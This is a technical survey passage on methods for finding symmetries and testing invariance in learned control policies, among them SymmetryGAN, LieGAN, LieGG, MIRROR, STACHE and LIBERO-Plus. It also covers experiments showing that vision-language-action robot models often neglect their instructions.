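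The identity map, which leaves every point unchanged, always belongs to the family and preserves the data. A generator that starts close to it will end there, so the analyst has to restart the search from many random points. If the data have a continuous family of symmetries, such as all rotations, the search has zero chance of ending exactly at the identity, but a rotation by a fraction of a degree is hardly more useful. An extra term in the loss can steer the search towards maps that return every point to where it started after a chosen number of applications. With seven applications and a round cloud of data, the search found the seven rotations by multiples of a seventh of a turn, including the identity.

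Desai and colleagues then studied simulated particle collisions that produce two jets, or sprays of particles. Four numbers describe the jets' momenta across the beam. The generator could turn each jet by its own angle, but it learned to turn both by the same angle, because the jets fly apart in nearly opposite directions. A search on the pusher's recordings should likewise find that the ball and its target have to turn together.

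Desai and colleagues next searched all rotations of the four numbers, which are described by six angles, and measured how much each rotation changed the distribution of the jets' directions. Random rotations scored 0.37 and 0.34 for the two jets, and the rotations they found scored 0.0058 and 0.0090. Sampling noise alone gives 0.0010, so these are close to exact symmetries. But each run of SymmetryGAN yields a single transformation, and they had no simple way to tell which group the transformations belonged to.

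### Learning a whole group

LieGAN, the method in *Generative Adversarial Symmetry Discovery*, learns a continuous group in one run. It uses the fact that such groups, called Lie groups, are generated by small steps. For example, a rotation by a tiny angle ε moves the point (x, y) to about (x − εy, y + εx). The matrix L with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0) describes this step, and repeating the step produces the rotation by any angle θ, written exp(θL). L is called an infinitesimal generator of the group, and is unrelated to the generator in a GAN.

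LieGAN learns one or more matrices Lᵢ. For each data point, it draws random weights wᵢ, builds the transformation exp(Σ wᵢLᵢ) and applies it to both the input and the output. Training adjusts the matrices until a discriminator can no longer distinguish transformed pairs from original ones. One penalty discourages transformations that hardly change the data, and another discourages matrices that resemble each other.

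The symmetries LieGAN finds relate to the policy if the analyst pairs states with actions, and to the environment if the analyst pairs each state and action with the next state. The data also has to be balanced. The LieGAN paper proves that a group of rotations can match the data exactly if every orientation is equally common. Otherwise, it proves only that, under some assumptions, a partly correct set of matrices scores better than a completely wrong one.

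On simulated data of two bodies orbiting each other, LieGAN learned a matrix with a cosine similarity of 0.9998 to the true rotation matrix, where 1 is a perfect match. SymmetryGAN found only a quarter turn. The paper then used each result to add transformed copies to the training data of a network that predicts the bodies' motion. The network's error was 0.085 without the copies, 0.00068 with SymmetryGAN's quarter turn, 0.000038 with LieGAN's rotations, and 0.000014 with the true rotations.

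The analyst has to choose how many matrices to learn. Describing the symmetries of special relativity in particle-jet data takes six. When LieGAN learned seven, six were approximately rotations and changes of velocity. The seventh scaled all the quantities by about the same amount, which is not one of those symmetries.

LieGAN cannot find reflections, because the matrix exp(L) always has a positive determinant and a reflection has a negative one. So it would have missed the reflection symmetry that the pusher's Policy 1 breaks. A square pen is also a problem, because it is symmetric under quarter turns but not under rotations by the angles in between. For such cases LieGAN can draw its weights only from whole numbers, and with this setting it recovered a sevenfold rotation almost exactly.

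### Extracting symmetries from a trained network

SymmetryGAN and LieGAN learn from data. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2022), in *LieGG*, instead start from a trained network F and calculate which transformations leave its output unchanged. If F is invariant under every exp(tA), then a tiny step in the direction Ax must not change F, so

∇F(x) · Ax = 0

at every x. The gradient ∇F(x) is available for any differentiable network, and the unknown entries of A enter the equation linearly. Each data point therefore supplies one linear equation, and standard software solves them all together.

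For example, let F(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + x₂², whose gradient is (2x₁, 2x₂). The point (1, 0) gives A₁₁ = 0, and (0, 1) gives A₂₂ = 0. The point (1, 1) gives A₁₁ + A₁₂ + A₂₁ + A₂₂ = 0, so A₁₂ = −A₂₁. The only solutions are multiples of the rotation matrix L, as expected, because F depends only on the distance from the origin.

Trained networks seldom satisfy such equations exactly, so the calculation ranks possible matrices by how strongly they violate the equations on average. This average violation also measures how invariant the network is. Moskalev and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits at random angles. A six-layer network learned a nearly clean rotation, but a two-layer network trained on data with the same symmetry learned a rotation mixed with some scaling and shearing. More accurate networks tended to be more invariant, but the correlation was moderate (0.49), and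 some equally accurate networks had learned different symmetries.

Applying LieGG to a policy avoids the problem of separating the policy from the environment, because the calculation involves no dynamics. It requires access to the network, and the result holds only for the kinds of states the analyst feeds in. LieGG finds only continuous groups of linear maps, so it misses reflections and isolated quarter turns. It also detects invariance, whereas a good controller is usually equivariant. To find equivariances, the analyst could add a second unknown matrix B for the action and solve J(x)Ax = Bπ(x), where J(x) contains the derivatives of the policy's outputs with respect to the state. The equation is still linear in the unknowns A and B.

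*Learning Operators for Symmetry Discovery* (Karjol, Laxmi and AP, 2026) extends the search to symmetries that satisfy the equation with a different direction at every state. This brings back the surplus that worried Tombs and Lester. A function with one output always has directions in which it stays constant, just as a walker can cross a hillside without changing height. A policy with 14 inputs and two motor commands has at least 12 such directions at every state, whatever it has learned. We learn about the policy only from a pattern that holds across many states, such as a single matrix A.

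Karjol and colleagues point out that LieGAN has to start over for every dataset. They trained one estimator on 40,005 functions with known symmetries, so a new function needs only a calculation. This would help an auditor comparing many versions of a policy.

### Learned symmetries on a robot arm

Linear maps are not enough to describe how camera images change when a drawer is turned. *MIRROR*, the October 2026 method from Liu and colleagues that learns to transform images and commands together, handles such cases, but its search is narrower. The analyst specifies the group, here the rotations of the plane, and training finds only how that group acts on the images and commands.

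One network first compresses each image to 16 numbers. A second network turns these into 64 numbers, of which 32 are grouped into pairs and rotated while the other 32 stay fixed, and a decoder converts the result back. Because the rotation acts on numbers inside the network, rotating the pairs by 90° need not turn the drawer by 90°.

The four simulated tasks were opening a drawer, closing it, dropping a cube into a pot and lifting a hammer. A scripted controller supplied 100,000 training steps for each. The learned transformations changed the horizontal part of the command along with the scene and left the vertical part almost unchanged, as a rotation of the table should.

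Liu and colleagues also varied the number of transformed scenes over which their policy averages its predictions. For comparison, they adapted SymmetryGAN and LaLiGAN, a successor of LieGAN that learns a representation in which curved symmetries become linear. The average success rates depended on the number of versions:

| Source of the symmetry | 2 versions | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRROR | 80.2% | 81.9% | 83.6% | 85.1% |
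| Adapted SymmetryGAN | 79.5% | 76.4% | 73.5% | 71.0% |
| Adapted LaLiGAN | 79.3% | 74.7% | 70.2% | 71.2% |
| Designed by hand | 78.0% | 79.6% | 77.9% | 79.3% |

The plain policy, with no symmetry built in, succeeded 80.5% of the time. MIRROR raised this rate by 4.6 percentage points, while the symmetries from the two older GAN methods lowered it. The largest drop was in hammer lifting, where the adapted SymmetryGAN reduced success from 81.8% to 49.8%.

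A likely reason is that the older methods' transformations do not combine as rotations should. Liu and colleagues measured this mismatch as 1.99 for SymmetryGAN and 1.84 for LaLiGAN, but 0.72 for MIRROR. A method can have this problem even if its transformed copies closely match the recordings. On the drawer-opening task, SymmetryGAN's copies were slightly closer to the original data than MIRROR's, but its policy succeeded 66.3% of the time, compared with 71.7% for MIRROR's.

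### Better control and correct symmetries

The 85.1% shows that MIRROR's transformations are useful to this kind of policy on these tasks, but not that they are correct, since a wrong symmetry can also help. The hand-designed version rotates the camera image like a flat photograph, which is wrong for a camera in front of the table, yet it raised success in hammer lifting from 81.8% to 85.1%. Averaging 16 predictions may also cancel some of a network's random errors, whatever the transformations are.

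The two-body experiment contains a more extreme case. An adapted version of an earlier method, Augerino, found a matrix with a cosine similarity of only 0.49 to the true rotation. Building this wrong symmetry into the structure of the prediction network reduced the error about 90-fold compared with a plain network. Using it to produce transformed copies of the training data raised the error about 17-fold.

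A correct symmetry can also fail to improve control. The plain policy may already have learned it, or may succeed so often that it has little room to improve, as in drawer closing (88.1% without MIRROR and 89.8% with it). The analyst can check the symmetry more directly by turning the drawer in a simulator, rendering the new image and comparing it with the one the learned transformation produces.

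Better control would not show how the plain policy behaves either, because averaging over transformed scenes is designed to push the new policy towards equivariance. The recordings came from the scripted controller, so the learned symmetry reflects both the task and the script. To study a particular policy, the analyst would have to record that policy.

### Choosing a search

*LieDiscover* (2026) makes the general criticism that symmetry searches remain limited to the families of transformations their designers chose. The methods also differ in what they need and in whose symmetry they find:

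| Method | What it needs | Whose symmetry it finds | Transformations it can express |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-list test | recordings and a candidate | the recordings' | any that the analyst can write down |
| SymmetryGAN | recordings and a reference distribution | the recordings' | linear maps with shifts, including reflections; one per run |
| LieGAN | input–output pairs and the number of matrices | the data's; the policy's or the environment's if the pairing isolates it and the data are balanced | continuous linear groups and discrete rotations, but no reflections |
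| LieGG | a trained network and sample inputs | the network's | continuous linear groups that leave the output unchanged |
| MIRROR | images, commands, rewards and a known group | the recordings' | non-linear changes of image and command |

In *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances*, Soleymani, Tahmasebi and colleagues (2026) note that deep learning methods for finding symmetries perform well in experiments but typically lack guarantees. They prove a guarantee for a narrower problem, in which the analyst specifies a finite group and the algorithm finds the members that leave an unknown function unchanged.

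Suppose a policy receives a list of ten objects, which has 3,628,800 possible orders. The algorithm samples reorderings at random, keeps those that the data support, and combines them to obtain the remaining symmetries. This is efficient only if the true symmetries make up a sizeable share of all possible reorderings. They do for a policy that treats the first object differently but ignores the order of the others, since one reordering in ten leaves the first object in place.

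Whatever the search method, the analyst should test the result on runs that the search did not use, because the search fitted the transformation to the others. Chiu and Bloem-Reddy intend their tests for symmetries that an algorithm learned from data as well as for those that a person proposes. An analyst who prefers a discriminator can divide the log into three parts, one for the search, one for training a new discriminator and one for measuring its accuracy.

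## Changing the policy's inputs and watching its actions

An analyst who has only recordings cannot tell which of two features a policy uses if they always occur together. Bastani and colleagues' pole-balancing controller, for instance, could have relied on either the cart's position or its velocity to choose its push. To separate the two, the analyst intervenes by changing one input, holding the others fixed, and comparing the actions. For example, the analyst can shift the cart's position by half a metre without changing its velocity or the pole's angle. If the push stays the same, that shift does not affect it in that state.

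Comparing the policy's actions on one input before and after a change doesn't involve the environment, so wind, gravity and lopsided start states can't distort the result. The analyst must be able to run the policy on chosen inputs, but doesn't need its parameters. If the policy is deterministic, one changed action proves that it depends on the input, but an unchanged action proves much less, because a larger change, or the same change in another state, might still alter the action.

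### Which input to change

Some inputs contain the same information twice. In *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, Malili (2026) studied simulated robot arms whose policies receive 23 numbers, including an object's position and its position relative to the gripper. Changing only the object's position would create an impossible scene, so Malili recalculated the relative position each time.

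Removing one input at a time can also miss a dependence when other inputs carry the same information. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament with 100 members, where parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has two. A bill needs a simple majority. If all three parties vote for it, the bill still passes without any one of them, so removing one party at a time would suggest that no party matters. The Shapley value averages the effect of adding a party over every order in which the parties could join, and gives each party one third of the credit. The paper applies the same calculation to the features that an agent observes. The exact calculation covers every subset of the features, which is 16,384 subsets for the pusher's 14 numbers, so larger problems need approximations.

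Robots with two cameras have this kind of redundancy. Fei and colleagues replaced the images from both cameras with black frames, and success fell to nearly zero. When they blacked out only the camera that views the whole scene and left the one on the robot's wrist, three models still succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of runs. The wrist camera also helps explain why some models coped well with changes in lighting, which mostly affect the other view.

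### Holding the random noise fixed

Many robot policies, including diffusion and flow-matching policies, generate an action by starting from random noise and refining it in several steps. The same input can therefore produce a different action each time, so when two inputs lead to different actions, part of the difference may come from the noise.

Suppose noise gives one coordinate of a movement command a standard deviation of 3 mm, and changing the input shifts that coordinate by 1 mm. With fresh noise for each query, the difference between two commands has a standard deviation of 3√2, or about 4.2 mm, so the analyst needs about 72 pairs to reduce the standard error to 0.5 mm. Starting both queries from the same noise, a technique called common random numbers, cancels most of this variation if the policy responds to the noise in much the same way in both. A few pairs may then be enough.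 Malili used this technique to measure how strongly a policy's commands respond to the object's reported position, shifting the position by 5 mm in either direction at each state and averaging the result over eight draws of the noise.

Paired actions can differ even when a stochastic policy is invariant, because invariance only requires the distribution of its actions to stay the same. For example, a policy might pass an obstacle on the left or the right with equal probability. After a change of wall colour, the noise that used to send it left might send it right, and vice versa. Every pair of actions would then differ, but the distribution would not. The average difference would be zero, but it would also be zero if the policy switched to driving straight at the obstacle. Collecting many actions for each version of the input and comparing the two samples with a classifier two-sample test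 is therefore safer.

In a closed-loop rollout, the policy's own actions determine what it observes next. The analyst can give both versions the same start state and random seed so that neither gets an easier start. But the two runs produce different scenes as soon as their actions differ, so the shared seed doesn't keep them comparable for long.

### One action or a whole run

A policy has action-level invariance to a change if it chooses the same action, or the same distribution of actions, with and without the change. It has success-level invariance if it completes the task equally often either way. Beechey and colleagues similarly distinguish an agent's behaviour, meaning its choice of action, from its outcomes, such as the reward it collects. They show that explanations can mislead when they mix the two.

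A policy's success rate can stay nearly constant while its actions change. Higham, Izzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Success All You Need?*, measured how vision-language-action models move in successful runs. With new background textures, the model π0.5 succeeded in 97.1% of runs on one set of simulated tasks, down from 98.8%, but the typical successful run took 10.3% longer and the gripper opened and closed 26.4% more. Extra gripper movement can mean that the robot dropped the object and picked it up again, which matters if the object is a full cup.

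Models with similar success rates can also behave differently. When the camera moved, π0.5 succeeded in 69.7% of runs and another model, VLANeXt, in 68.0%. In successful runs, gripper movement rose by 37.8% for π0.5 and by only 2.5% for VLANeXt. The movement figures leave out failed runs, so they may understate how much the behaviour changed.

An analyst might hope to find a size of action change that is too small to matter. *Beyond Reconstruction* tested this by adding random noise to the commands of policies for several simulated tasks. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2026) reports these success rates for three of them:

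| Task | No noise | Noise of strength 0.07 | Noise of strength 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 100% | 100% | 64.3% |
| Can | 97.0% | 93.7% | 17.3% |
| Square | 79.0% | 82.0% | 2.7% |

The small noise did little harm, but the larger noise hurt some tasks far more than others, so no single threshold suits every task.

Conversely, success can differ even when the actions are nearly the same. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compares four copies of SmolVLA trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds. Their errors in predicting held-out actions differed by about 1%, but on a real arm they started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of ten runs. This experiment varied the policy rather than its input, but it shows that a small average difference in actions can hide a large difference at a critical moment.

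Malili found a similar gap after changing an input. Malili trained the policies on demonstrations after adding random errors to the object's position. The gripper's own position also indicated where the object was, because the people giving the demonstrations steered towards it. The trained policies relied on the gripper's position and gave less weight to the noisy reading. A diffusion policy for picking up a can, trained with 12 mm of noise, responded to a shift in the reading only about a quarter as strongly as one trained without noise.

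This insensitivity did not last through a whole run. Malili added a constant 10 mm error to the reading and recorded where the gripper closed. All 15 policies that passed the checks for a fair test followed the false reading more than their single actions had suggested, and eight followed it at least 80% of the way.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the policy estimates the object's position from the gripper's position, and aims a quarter of the way from that estimate to the reading. If the estimate starts out correct and the reading is 10 mm too far to the right, the first aim is 2.5 mm off. Once the gripper has moved there, the estimate is also 2.5 mm off. The next aim is 2.5 + 0.25 × 7.5 = 4.4 mm off, and after eight rounds the error is 9 mm. The gripper's position is a good clue in the demonstrations, where a person chose it, but during a run it only reflects the policy's earlier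 guesses.

The policies that looked most robust in the single-action test also performed worst. Even with perfect readings, the diffusion policies that handled the can succeeded in 100% of runs when trained without noise, 88% when trained with 6 mm of noise, 65% with 12 mm and 22% with 24 mm. Their sensitivity to the reading fell in the same order. Malili does not conclude that the low sensitivity caused the failures, because a curve based on the training noise predicts success equally well. All of these experiments used simulated robots and artificial noise.

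### STACHE's map around one decision

When a policy can face only a small number of situations, an analyst can try every nearby input. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025) does this to explain a single decision, using only queries to the policy. The explanation consists of the region around the current state in which the action stays the same and the smallest changes to the state that alter the action.

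Both parts require a measure of distance. The analyst describes each state by a list of factors. Some are numerical, such as a row number, and others are categorical, such as a colour. The distance between two states is

d(s, s′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| over the numerical factors + the number of categorical factors that differ.

In a grid, two states are neighbours if their distance is 1. Moving one row is a distance of 1, and so is replacing any colour with any other.

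The robustness region of a state s₀ contains every state reachable from s₀ by steps between neighbours without the policy's action changing. It excludes states that have the same action but can be reached only through states with a different action. A minimal counterfactual is a state with a different action from s₀ that is as close to s₀ as possible.

A breadth-first search, which examines nearer states before more distant ones, finds both:

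1. Put s₀ in a queue and record the policy's action there.
2. Take the first state from the queue and ask the policy for its action.
3. If the action matches the one for s₀, add the state to the region and put all its neighbours that have not yet been in the queue at the end. If the action differs, record the state as a counterfactual and do not go beyond it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty, then keep the recorded counterfactuals closest to s₀.

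The search can't miss the nearest counterfactual, because every state closer to s₀ has the original action and so belongs to the region.

#### The taxi

Elashkin and Grumberg's main example is Taxi, a standard test problem in which a taxi on a five-by-five grid picks up a passenger and drives them to a destination. Four factors describe the state: the taxi's row, its column, the passenger's location (one of four landmarks, or in the taxi) and the destination (one of the landmarks). This gives 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 500 states.

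In the first state they examine, the taxi and the passenger are at landmark R, in the top-left corner, and the passenger wants to go to landmark Y. The fully trained policy picks up the passenger.

The starting state has nine neighbours: two in which the taxi is one cell away, four in which the passenger is somewhere else, and three with another destination. The region contains three states that differ only in the destination, so the policy still chooses pickup in two of the nine neighbours and a different action in the other seven. These seven are the minimal counterfactuals. The search then expands the two matching neighbours, each of which has six new neighbours. The policy must choose a different action in all twelve, since the region has only three states. The explanation takes 22 queries out of a possible 500.

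The result makes sense for a pickup, which requires the taxi and the passenger to be in exactly these places but hardly depends on the destination. The destination that changes the action is probably R, since a passenger already at the destination does not need a taxi.

In the second state, the taxi is in the top row, one cell to the right of the corner. The passenger is waiting at Y, and the policy drives south. The region contains 125 states, a quarter of the total. The policy still drives south for many combinations of passenger location and destination, as long as the taxi stays in the upper part of the grid.

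Elashkin and Grumberg compare the regions at three stages of training:

| Policy | At the pickup | On the way to the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | drives north into a wall; 9 states | not reported |
| Half-trained | picks up the passenger; 3 states | drives north, away from the passenger; 1 state |
| Fully trained | picks up the passenger; 3 states | drives south; 125 states |

The size of a region therefore doesn't show whether an action is right. The untrained policy's senseless move north is stable over three times as many states as the trained policy's pickup. A policy that always drove south would have the largest possible region, all 500 states, and would never deliver a passenger. A small region can belong to a correct action, because a pickup is correct in only a few states. But the half-trained policy's region of one state belongs to a wrong move that any single change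 to the input would alter.

The analyst has to judge the region's size against what the task requires, and should look at which factors vary inside the region as well as how many states it contains. In a problem as small as Taxi, the analyst could compute the optimal policy and compare its region with the trained policy's, state by state.

Elashkin and Grumberg's other example is harder to judge. An agent in an empty room has to walk to a goal. In one state, the region for its step forward contains 16 states, which form a corridor leading towards the goal. In another, the region contains only two states, and moving the agent up by one cell makes it turn right instead. They interpret the small region as a sign of a brittle policy. However, the goal is diagonally across the room, so a turn can also lead towards it, with perhaps one extra step. The policy's action is sensitive to a small change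 in position there, but its success may hardly suffer.

#### Where the map stops working

The exact search needs discrete states. Dividing each of the pusher's 14 numbers into ten intervals would give 10¹⁴ states, and a stable action could have a region too large to list. Elashkin and Grumberg offer a shorter version of the search that stops once it has found all the nearest counterfactuals. It still works only on a grid, and a coarse grid can miss a narrow band of states where the action changes.

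The analyst also chooses the factors, which affects the answer. In Taxi, moving the passenger to the opposite corner counts as one step, but driving the taxi there takes eight. If the factors were distances from taxi to passenger instead of absolute positions, different states would be neighbours and the regions would change. Camera pixels make poor factors because a change to one pixel has no meaning for the task.

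The map can include states that never occur. In Taxi, only 404 of the 500 states are reachable, and most of the others have the passenger waiting at the destination before the ride. A policy isn't trained in such states, so its action there may be arbitrary, and a counterfactual among them does not reveal a risk in normal use.

Elashkin and Grumberg also assume a deterministic policy. For a stochastic one, the analyst would have to decide when two distributions of actions count as the same. Because the search looks for identical actions, it misses equivariances, such as when a policy correctly mirrors its actions in response to a mirrored input.

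### Seven kinds of change for ten robot models

Nobody can enumerate the camera images that a robot might receive, so researchers who study vision-language-action models choose the kinds of change they care about and count successes. Fei and colleagues did this in LIBERO-Plus. It builds on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks in four suites, which test where objects are, which object to handle, what to do with them, and longer jobs. They tested ten models with seven kinds of change. The table gives the drop in success rate in percentage points, averaged over the ten models, and the range between the least and the most affected model:

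| Kind of change | Average drop | Smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position and angle | 62 | 19 to 91 |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 45 to 88 |
| Image noise, such as blur or fog | 40 | 10 to 70 |
| Extra objects or a moved target | 30 | 15 to 61 |
| Lighting | 30 | 6 to 72 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 14 to 50 |
| Background textures | 23 | 3 to 65 |

These averages depend heavily on the choice of models. Four of the ten are versions of OpenVLA, and a fifth, RIPT-VLA, is built on one of them. The averages also depend on which cameras the models use. OpenVLA-OFT, which has a wrist camera, lost 37.4 points when the scene camera moved, while the version without the wrist camera lost 78.5.

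Changes can also lower the success rate more together than their separate effects suggest. In a further test of OpenVLA-OFT, the success rate was 57.3% with a moved camera, 39.1% with a new starting pose and 19.1% with both. Independent effects would give about 22% or 23%. The gap is small, but Fei and colleagues found that most pairs of changes interacted in this way.

The best of the original models succeeded in 69.6% of the benchmark's 10,030 test cases. Higham and colleagues cite later results of 83.9% for VLANeXt and 85.7% for π0.5. Despite VLANeXt's high average, its success rate on the suite of different goals fell from 97.8% to 50.2% when the instructions were reworded.

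### Robustness or neglect

The models lost an average of 25.3 points when the instructions were reworded. Fei and colleagues were surprised that the loss was so small, since some of the new instructions are strange. For example, "push the plate to the front of the stove" became a request to propel a flat surface used for holding food towards an area for adjusting cooking heat. OpenVLA lost 49.7 points, but one version of OpenVLA-OFT lost only 14.0 and another 15.6. These two seemed to understand language best.

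Fei and colleagues considered three explanations. The models might understand the new wording, pick out a few keywords, or ignore the instruction and rely on the scene. The second was unlikely, because success barely fell even when the rewording replaced the keywords. They ran two further interventions to decide between the first and third.

The first test, a blank instruction, badly hurt OpenVLA-OFT's performance only on the longer tasks. This test is weak by itself, because a model that succeeds without an instruction may still follow one when it has it. Success shows only that the scene contains enough information to complete the task.

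The scene can contain nearly all the information a policy needs to identify its task. *LangForce* (2026) describes a model trained without instructions that succeeded in 44.6% of runs on 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with instructions. The training and test scenes were so similar that the model could usually work out the task from the image.

The second intervention, a request for a different object in the same scene, cut success nearly to zero. The models could have understood the request but been unable to carry it out, so Fei and colleagues also watched the runs. The robot nearly always stuck to the original task. When asked for butter, for example, it still put the alphabet soup in the basket. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) calls such cases counterfactual failures, in which a model repeats a familiar behaviour for the scene regardless of the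 instruction.

The combination of a change that should not matter and one that should is the standard way to tell robustness from neglect. A robust policy uses an input and still acts correctly when the input changes in irrelevant ways. A policy that neglects an input also acts the same, but only because the input has little or no influence on it. The two look identical until the analyst changes something that ought to alter the action:

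| Same request, new wording | New request, same scene | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| completes the task | carries out the new request | robustness |
| completes the task | carries out the old task | neglect |
| fails | carries out the new request | uses the instruction, but depends on its wording |
| fails | carries out neither task | no conclusion without closer study |

The test works for other inputs too. An engineer who finds that the pusher ignores small errors in the target's position should also move the target a long way. If the arm still pushes the ball to the old place, the policy has memorised where the target usually is. Fei and colleagues found that adding unfamiliar objects to the scene did little harm to several robot models, but moving the target object caused a large drop in performance. This suggests that the models had learned where the target usually is instead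 of what it looks like.

How much a policy neglects its instructions also depends on the situation. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded with 99.0% of the reworded instructions on the suite of different objects, but with only 53.2% on the suite of different goals. The tasks in the second suite share a scene, so the model cannot infer the goal from the image. An auditor who tested only the first suite could wrongly conclude that wording never matters to this model.

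### Following the scene or recalling a place

A robot that fails to fetch the requested object may still have used the instruction. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used two interventions on six vision-language-action models to distinguish such failures from ones where the robot ignored the instruction. They recorded where the gripper first closed instead of whether the task succeeded, because that location shows where the robot was heading even if it later dropped the object.

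The first intervention was to swap the positions of the requested object and another object while keeping the instruction the same. Five of the models closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 runs, and never on the object. The sixth, π0.5, went to the old position in 121 of 200 runs and found the moved object in 42.

A return to the old place has two possible explanations. The robot may follow the scene and do whatever it learned to do there. Or it may follow the instruction, but only by recalling where the named object stood in the demonstrations. In the second intervention, Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the scene and asked for another object, one that stood somewhere other than its usual place. A robot that follows the scene goes to the location for the original task, one that recalls places goes to the new object's usual location, and one that looks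 for the object goes to the object. These are the places where the gripper first closed:

| Model | Runs | Location for the original task | Requested object's usual location | Requested object | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| π0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
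| π0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

The first three models mostly ignore the instruction, as Fei and colleagues concluded for OpenVLA-OFT. The last three respond to it, yet almost never go to the object in the image. All six would score close to zero for reaching the requested object, but for different reasons. An engineer would need to make the first group respond to the instruction and the second group connect it with the image.

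The size of the change also matters. In another set of scenes, π0.5 reached every object that had moved by less than 20 cm, 55% of those that had moved by 20 to 30 cm, and 24% of those that had moved further. π0 reached 42.5%, 0% and 0%, respectively. A test with only small displacements would have made it look as if π0.5 always goes to the object it sees.

Changing the input also leaves open whether a robot that returns to the old place cannot locate the moved object, or locates it but follows a stronger habit. Zhang and colleagues blocked connections inside π0.5 and found evidence for the second explanation in that model.

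### Swapping an instruction or a camera image

Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Velocity Steering for World Action Models*, ran a similar test on Fast-WAM, a robot model that learns to predict video as well as actions. They replaced one input at a time with material from elsewhere. In one condition, the robot received the instruction for a different task. In the other, it kept the correct instruction but received camera images from an unrelated recording, which played on as the run progressed. The robot's readings of its own joints stayed correct throughout. The tests covered 50 two-armed tasks in the RoboTwin benchmark, with tidy or randomised scenes, and the four LIBERO suites:

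| Input | RoboTwin, tidy | RoboTwin, randomised | LIBERO, long | LIBERO, spatial | LIBERO, object | LIBERO, goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 92.2% | 91.9% | 94.0% | 97.5% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Wrong instruction | 31.3% | 25.1% | 30.5% | 24.0% | 64.0% | 3.0% |
| Wrong images | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The robot often completes the original task despite the wrong instruction, but hardly ever with the wrong images. To Zhan and colleagues, this suggests that the model relies strongly on the images. They warn that it does not prove the model ignores language, because the wrong instruction still greatly reduces success. A model that ignored the text completely would have kept its 92% success rate on the randomised scenes.

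If the model succeeds at its usual rate when it follows the scene and always fails otherwise, the 25.1% would mean that it follows the scene in about 27% of runs. The same rough calculation gives 65% for the LIBERO object suite and 3% for the goal suite, where the scene doesn't reveal the task.

Even these runs may not show that the policy neglects its instructions, because an instruction from another task can ask for something that the scene does not contain. A robot asked to stack bowls in a room without bowls cannot obey, so doing the usual task there is not evidence that it ignored the words. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by always asking for an object that was present.

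The failure with the wrong images is not a weakness, because any policy that uses its cameras should fail if they show another room. Nor does it prove that the policy needs images, because these images contradicted the joint readings, and such a contradiction may disrupt a policy even if it could have managed without images.

Zhan and colleagues also compared the model's outputs directly, but a high similarity score can wrongly suggest that the model ignores the instruction. Fast-WAM generates an action by flow matching. It starts from random noise and repeatedly predicts a velocity, the direction from the noise towards an action. They computed this velocity twice from the same noisy action and images, once with the real instruction and once with the average of 8,192 training instructions. The cosine similarity between the two velocities was about 0.94 to 0.95, where 1 means the same direction.

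Two instructions can produce similar velocities even when they call for different actions, because much of each velocity comes from the noise, which is the same in both. Suppose the noise is the point (3, 4), one instruction calls for the action (1, 0), and another calls for (0, 1). The cosine similarity of the two actions is 0. In Zhan and colleagues' convention, the velocity is the noise minus the action, which gives (2, 4) and (3, 3). The cosine similarity of these velocities is 18/(√20 × √18), or 0.95. Comparing the actions after both calculations finish shows whether the instruction changes what the robot does.

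## Looking for the invariance inside the network

Changing a policy's inputs shows whether its action depends on them, but not what happens to the information inside the network. A controller that steers identically in front of a white wall and a green one may discard the colour in its first layer, or carry it to the last layer without using it. An engineer planning to retrain the controller would want to know which, because the retrained controller might use the colour again if it is still present.

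Looking for an invariance inside the network requires access to its activations, the numbers its units compute for a given input. An analyst can compare the activations of two states, train a separate classifier on them to find out what information they contain, or copy them from one run into another and see whether the action changes.

### Comparing the activations of equivalent states

If two states produce identical activations in some layer, and later layers receive nothing else, the action must be the same. Trained networks rarely produce exactly equal activations, so analysts measure similarity instead. In representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, analysts record one layer's activations for every state, subtract their average, and compute the cosine similarity of every pair. They then average the similarity over the pairs of interest, such as all pairs of mirror-image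 states, and compare the result with the average over all pairs and with the result from the same network before training.

Halvagal and colleagues used this method on the larger maze mentioned earlier, a copy of one that neuroscientists built for mice. An agent sees the maze from above and must make six two-way choices to reach the goal. They trained two networks that differed only in their output layers. One learned with DQN (deep Q-network), which estimates how much reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. The other learned with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which adjusts the probabilities of the actions directly and estimates values only to steady training.

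DQN and PPO both solved the maze, but their networks represented its states differently. DQN's activations were similar for states that are equivalent under the maze's symmetry and dissimilar for states that only share a best action. PPO's activations showed the opposite pattern. Equivalent states have equal values, so learning to predict values encourages similar activations for them, whereas PPO mainly has to distinguish states that call for different actions.

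This contrast would mean little if equivalent pairs and pairs that share a best action were mostly the same pairs. But only 5% of the pairs that share a best action are equivalent, so DQN's way of grouping states cannot explain PPO's. In the other direction, 62% of equivalent pairs share a best action. Halvagal and colleagues expect this to give DQN some similarity among same-action pairs, but the effect should be small because so few of those pairs are equivalent. The overlap should matter more for PPO. A network that grouped states purely by best action would treat 62% of equivalent pairs alike, compared with 30% of all pairs, and would seem to have learned part of the symmetry. PPO's low similarity for equivalent pairs suggests that it doesn't group states purely by action.

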